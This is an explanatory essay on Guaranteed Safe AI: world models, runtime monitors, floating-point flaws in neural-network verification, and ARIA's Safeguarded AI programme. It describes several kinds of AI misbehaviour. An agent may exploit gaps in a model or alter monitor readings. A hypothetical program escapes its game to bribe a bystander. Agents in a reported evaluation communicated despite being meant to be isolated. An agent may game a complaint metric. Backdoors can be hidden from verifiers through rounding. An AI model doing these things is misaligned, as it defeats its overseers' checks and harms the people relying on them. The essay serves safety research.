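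Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably to threaten humanity, and that sufficiently accurate world models must then be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a guarantee has to cover every route. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI, where nobody can audit it. Zou's *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026) adds that models learned from data are good at predicting what usually happens, whereas a safety argument depends on what would happen if conditions changed. For example, a learned model may associate poor visibility with collisions without representing how safety changes when a sensor starts to fail.

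Partial confidence in a model still supports a weaker guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Finding a trustworthy ε is difficult. Past data may show that the model is rarely wrong in ordinary situations, but an agent that searches widely for effective plans may reach unusual situations far more often.

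### Replacing a model that observations refute

A false model's predictions may conflict with sensor readings, so engineers can look for such conflicts while the system runs. The monitoring system MIMIC follows several models at once and gives each its own tracker, which uses SQUID to narrow the model or reject it. A suspicious reading can start a tracker for a possible fault.

Suppose the tank starts empty and an engineer worries that the valve has jammed shut. The tap still delivers water at a constant rate of between 4 and 8 litres a minute.

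| Minutes after the tap opens | Amount if the valve works | Amount if it has jammed | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20–47 litres | 40–80 litres | 44 litres |
| 15 | 23–56 litres | 60 litres or more | 66 litres |

The first reading fits both models, and the second rules out the normal one. An engineer who relied on the normal model alone would discover the fault at 15 minutes. An engineer tracking both models knows at 10 minutes that if the valve has jammed, the inflow is 4.4 litres a minute and an 80-litre tank will overflow after about 18 minutes. That leaves eight minutes to inspect the valve or shut the tap, instead of three. Kuipers describes using predictions this way to choose the next observation and to weigh the effort of a check against the harm of a disaster.

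A short list of models can cover infinitely many exact equations, but it covers only the kinds of fault on the list. If the readings contradict every model, the bounds no longer apply and the safest course is usually to stop. Running many trackers also takes computing power. According to Kuipers, the monitor must balance starting new trackers against dismissing old ones, and a method that uses only intervals has trouble setting aside a model that is very unlikely but not impossible.

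*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a similar safeguard for AI, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler, more cautious controller when observations depart from the model. One example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. Nobody had proved a limit on this approximation's error, but a monitor could detect when the ball behaved differently from the simulation.

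In the "black-box simplex" design, engineers have to prove only that, for at least the next two steps, the advanced controller will keep the system in states from which the backup controller can recover. They don't have to prove that the advanced controller is safe in the long run. If a prediction shows the system leaving the recoverable states, the backup takes over before that happens. A short proof is enough if the system repeats it continually, which also addresses the complaint that proofs about the physical world hold only for short periods.

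The backup depends on a model too. The vehicle's supervisor used a model in which the wind could add at most 0.5 m/s², so at 6 m/s it began to brake 12 metres from the wall. If the real wind adds 0.8 m/s², the vehicle needs 15 metres to stop. A monitor that detects the stronger wind when braking begins shows that the model is wrong, but too late to keep the vehicle from hitting the wall. Engineers therefore need to leave enough room to stop even when the error is detected late. Monitoring gives no protection when the first observation that contradicts the model is the accident itself, or when the agent can alter the readings.

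### Agents that are better than we are at finding options

Unlike a pump or a valve, a capable agent may find gaps in a model while searching for ways to do its task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, named one aspect of this difficulty after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as it did by making that move. Its programmers couldn't always predict its moves, but they knew that it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of less confidence about an agent's actions and more confidence about their outcome.

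Arbital contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. Before each turn, an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. The observer then has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. Forecasts of single actions, even well-calibrated ones, therefore can't simply be combined into a forecast of the result, because Deep Blue chooses its moves for where they lead. The bounds for the vehicle and for the filter on tool calls avoid this problem by assuming the worst permitted action at every step, so they would hold for both Deep Blue and RandomBlue.

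Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable in some domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or predict sharply what it can and can't do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

A bound on an agent's effects can hold even if no one foresees its strategies. A novice who knows only the rules of chess can prove that a chess program will never have more than nine queens, since it starts with one queen and eight pawns that can each be promoted to a queen. A limit on what an agent can spend from a travel account is the same kind of bound.

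Such a proof still requires knowledge of the rules. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich if, among other things, its known mechanics don't let us easily rule events out. Formal tic-tac-toe isn't rich, and a person who knows the basic strategies can always draw against a perfect player. But Yudkowsky adds that a real computer playing tic-tac-toe is also a physical object in a complicated world. If it could use its transistors as a radio and reach the internet, it could offer a bystander money to punch its opponent. This is far-fetched for a tic-tac-toe program, but the rules of a game don't limit everything the machine playing it can do.

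A modeller who lacks the relevant knowledge may not notice that a model is incomplete. Yudkowsky imagines showing a drawing of an air conditioner to somebody in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person might understand running cold river water over the walls, but wouldn't recognise the drawing as a solution because they don't know the physics that makes it work. A modeller from that time who tried to list every way to cool a house could leave out air conditioning and believe the list was complete. To bound an agent's effects, we need to know what each available action can do, even if we don't need to know which one the agent will choose.

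METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents in a July 2026 evaluation at OpenAI had communicated with one another, although they were supposed to be isolated. A bound that assumed isolation would not have applied to them, even if its proof was correct. A bound that allowed each agent to receive any message at any time could still have held, though it would have been looser. Engineers who assume isolation need separate evidence that it holds, and a monitor that can detect when it stops holding.

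### Harms that resist definition

The second premise requires the harm to be defined in quantities that the model contains. For a vehicle and a wall, the distance between them is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. In borderline cases, people also disagree about whether anyone has been harmed.

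A substitute that is easier to measure than what people care about may work until an agent optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the specification for a customer-service agent limits the number of complaints, the agent can meet it by making complaints hard to submit. A proof that the number stays low would then be correct, but customers would be no better off. The better an agent is at planning, the more accurately the specification has to match what people care about.

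*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a safety specification doesn't have to express everything people want. It can name the states to avoid in one setting, such as dangerous voltages in a power grid, and leave good performance to a separate requirement. A specification can also forbid much more than the harm itself, which keeps the second premise true but rules out some useful behaviour. Because the specification is written out, other people can inspect it, and narrow AI tools can search for surprising consequences before anyone relies on it.

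The response limits the scope of Guaranteed Safe AI, conceding that it is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The approach suits areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as power grids, supply chains and some research processes. Many harms that people fear from language models, including persuasion and bad medical advice, fall outside those areas.

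### When rounding breaks a proof

The third premise can fail because of a mistake in the proof, a bug in the verifier, or rounding. Most proofs about networks treat numbers as if they had unlimited digits, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, and round after nearly every operation. In the common 64-bit format, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because the format can't store 2⁵³ + 1 and the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. Computing the same sum in the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

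In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point errors can be exploited systematically. They dimmed photographs until a verifier could only just prove that small changes wouldn't alter the label. They then found changes within the proved limit that did alter the label when ordinary software ran the network. The errors differed between ways of running the same network, so they had to search separately for each one.

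Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether a certifier's certificates held for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. Other researchers had formally verified the certifier's soundness, and it does its own calculations exactly. It uses the same Lipschitz argument as for policies that choose among separate actions. It declares a label safe if the winning class leads every other by more than L × ε, where L is an upper bound on how fast that lead can change and ε is the permitted change to the image. L usually overestimates the real rate of change, so the slack might absorb the rounding errors.

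The model covered the real system for three normally trained image networks at the usual tolerances. Murray searched for ordinary digital images that would refute a certificate and found none. Certificates failed for some specially constructed inputs, but only at tolerances of about two millionths or less.

Murray then altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that it adds one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the output layer. With exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.02 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0. The network loses small differences that decide between classes in the same way.

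The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the permitted distance that the network labelled differently. Similar alterations to networks that classify clothing images and small photographs produced 204 and 370 false certificates. These are minimum counts, because the search may have missed others.

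*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes much larger hidden changes. In one network, a small sum like the one with 2⁵³, whose result depends on the number format, switches on a backdoor. The network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The researchers tested ten verifier set-ups, some of which used β-CROWN, a component of the contest winner α,β-CROWN, and all ten missed a backdoor that depended on the number format. Other versions of the backdoor responded to the order of additions, which can change with the processor or with how many images the software handles at once.

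Rounding seems to be a small risk for honestly trained networks with comfortable margins. It matters more when someone relies on a verifier's result to accept a network from an untrusted source. *TorchLean* (2026), which describes a way to represent networks in the proof language Lean, makes the wider point that a developer may prove a property of one version of a network but deploy another after exporting or compiling it.

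Engineers can make this premise hold. Murray's new certifier calculates a separate limit on the rounding error for every input within the tolerance and requires the winning class to lead by that much more. It rejects all the certificates that the searches had refuted. On most of the networks tested, it approves nearly as many correctly classified images as the old certifier did, and it still takes milliseconds per image. Engineers can also include the computer that runs the network in the model. Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis is sound for a deployed network if the network always adds numbers in one known order and the analysis uses the same order and rounding rules.

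### What AI-written proofs change

Claude Code and ChatGPT helped Murray develop the ideas and wrote the proofs in Rocq, a language in which a small program checks every step. Murray guided the work and audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. Readers don't have to trust the AI's reasoning, because the checker would reject a faulty step, but they do have to trust that the definitions describe real floating-point hardware and that the few axioms, which concern standard properties of matrices, are true. The separate Python program that issues the certificates was also written with AI and has not been proved correct.

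The largest programme built on Guaranteed Safe AI has changed direction, partly because proofs have become easier to produce. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has put £59 million into the programme, Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple directed at first. In 2024, its original thesis was that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Successful demonstrations were also supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

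In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned phase in which a dedicated team would have developed specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this phase to tools that let AI agents and people build models and proofs together.

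In 2026, ARIA also dropped the next round of demonstrations on physical systems and focused first on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat. The plan had rested on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and rapid progress had "falsified" it. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says the plan also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for instance by using AI to produce software with proofs of correctness.

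These reasons do not include a finding that world models are impossible, and ARIA says its conviction in the vision is unchanged. But the programme has moved to an area where the first premise is easier to satisfy, because code defines much of what a program can do and a supply chain has no equivalent. Ammann also cites practical evidence that proved software can withstand attack. In an American military research programme, proved components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained red-teaming on real systems, one of them a helicopter with a crew.

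Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that expose hidden assumptions and edge cases, and runtime monitors that compare observations with the model. For example, an AI can now prove in Rocq that a tank will not overflow if at most 8 litres a minute flow in and at least 9.6 flow out when the water is at the brim, but someone still has to check that no second tap feeds the real tank.
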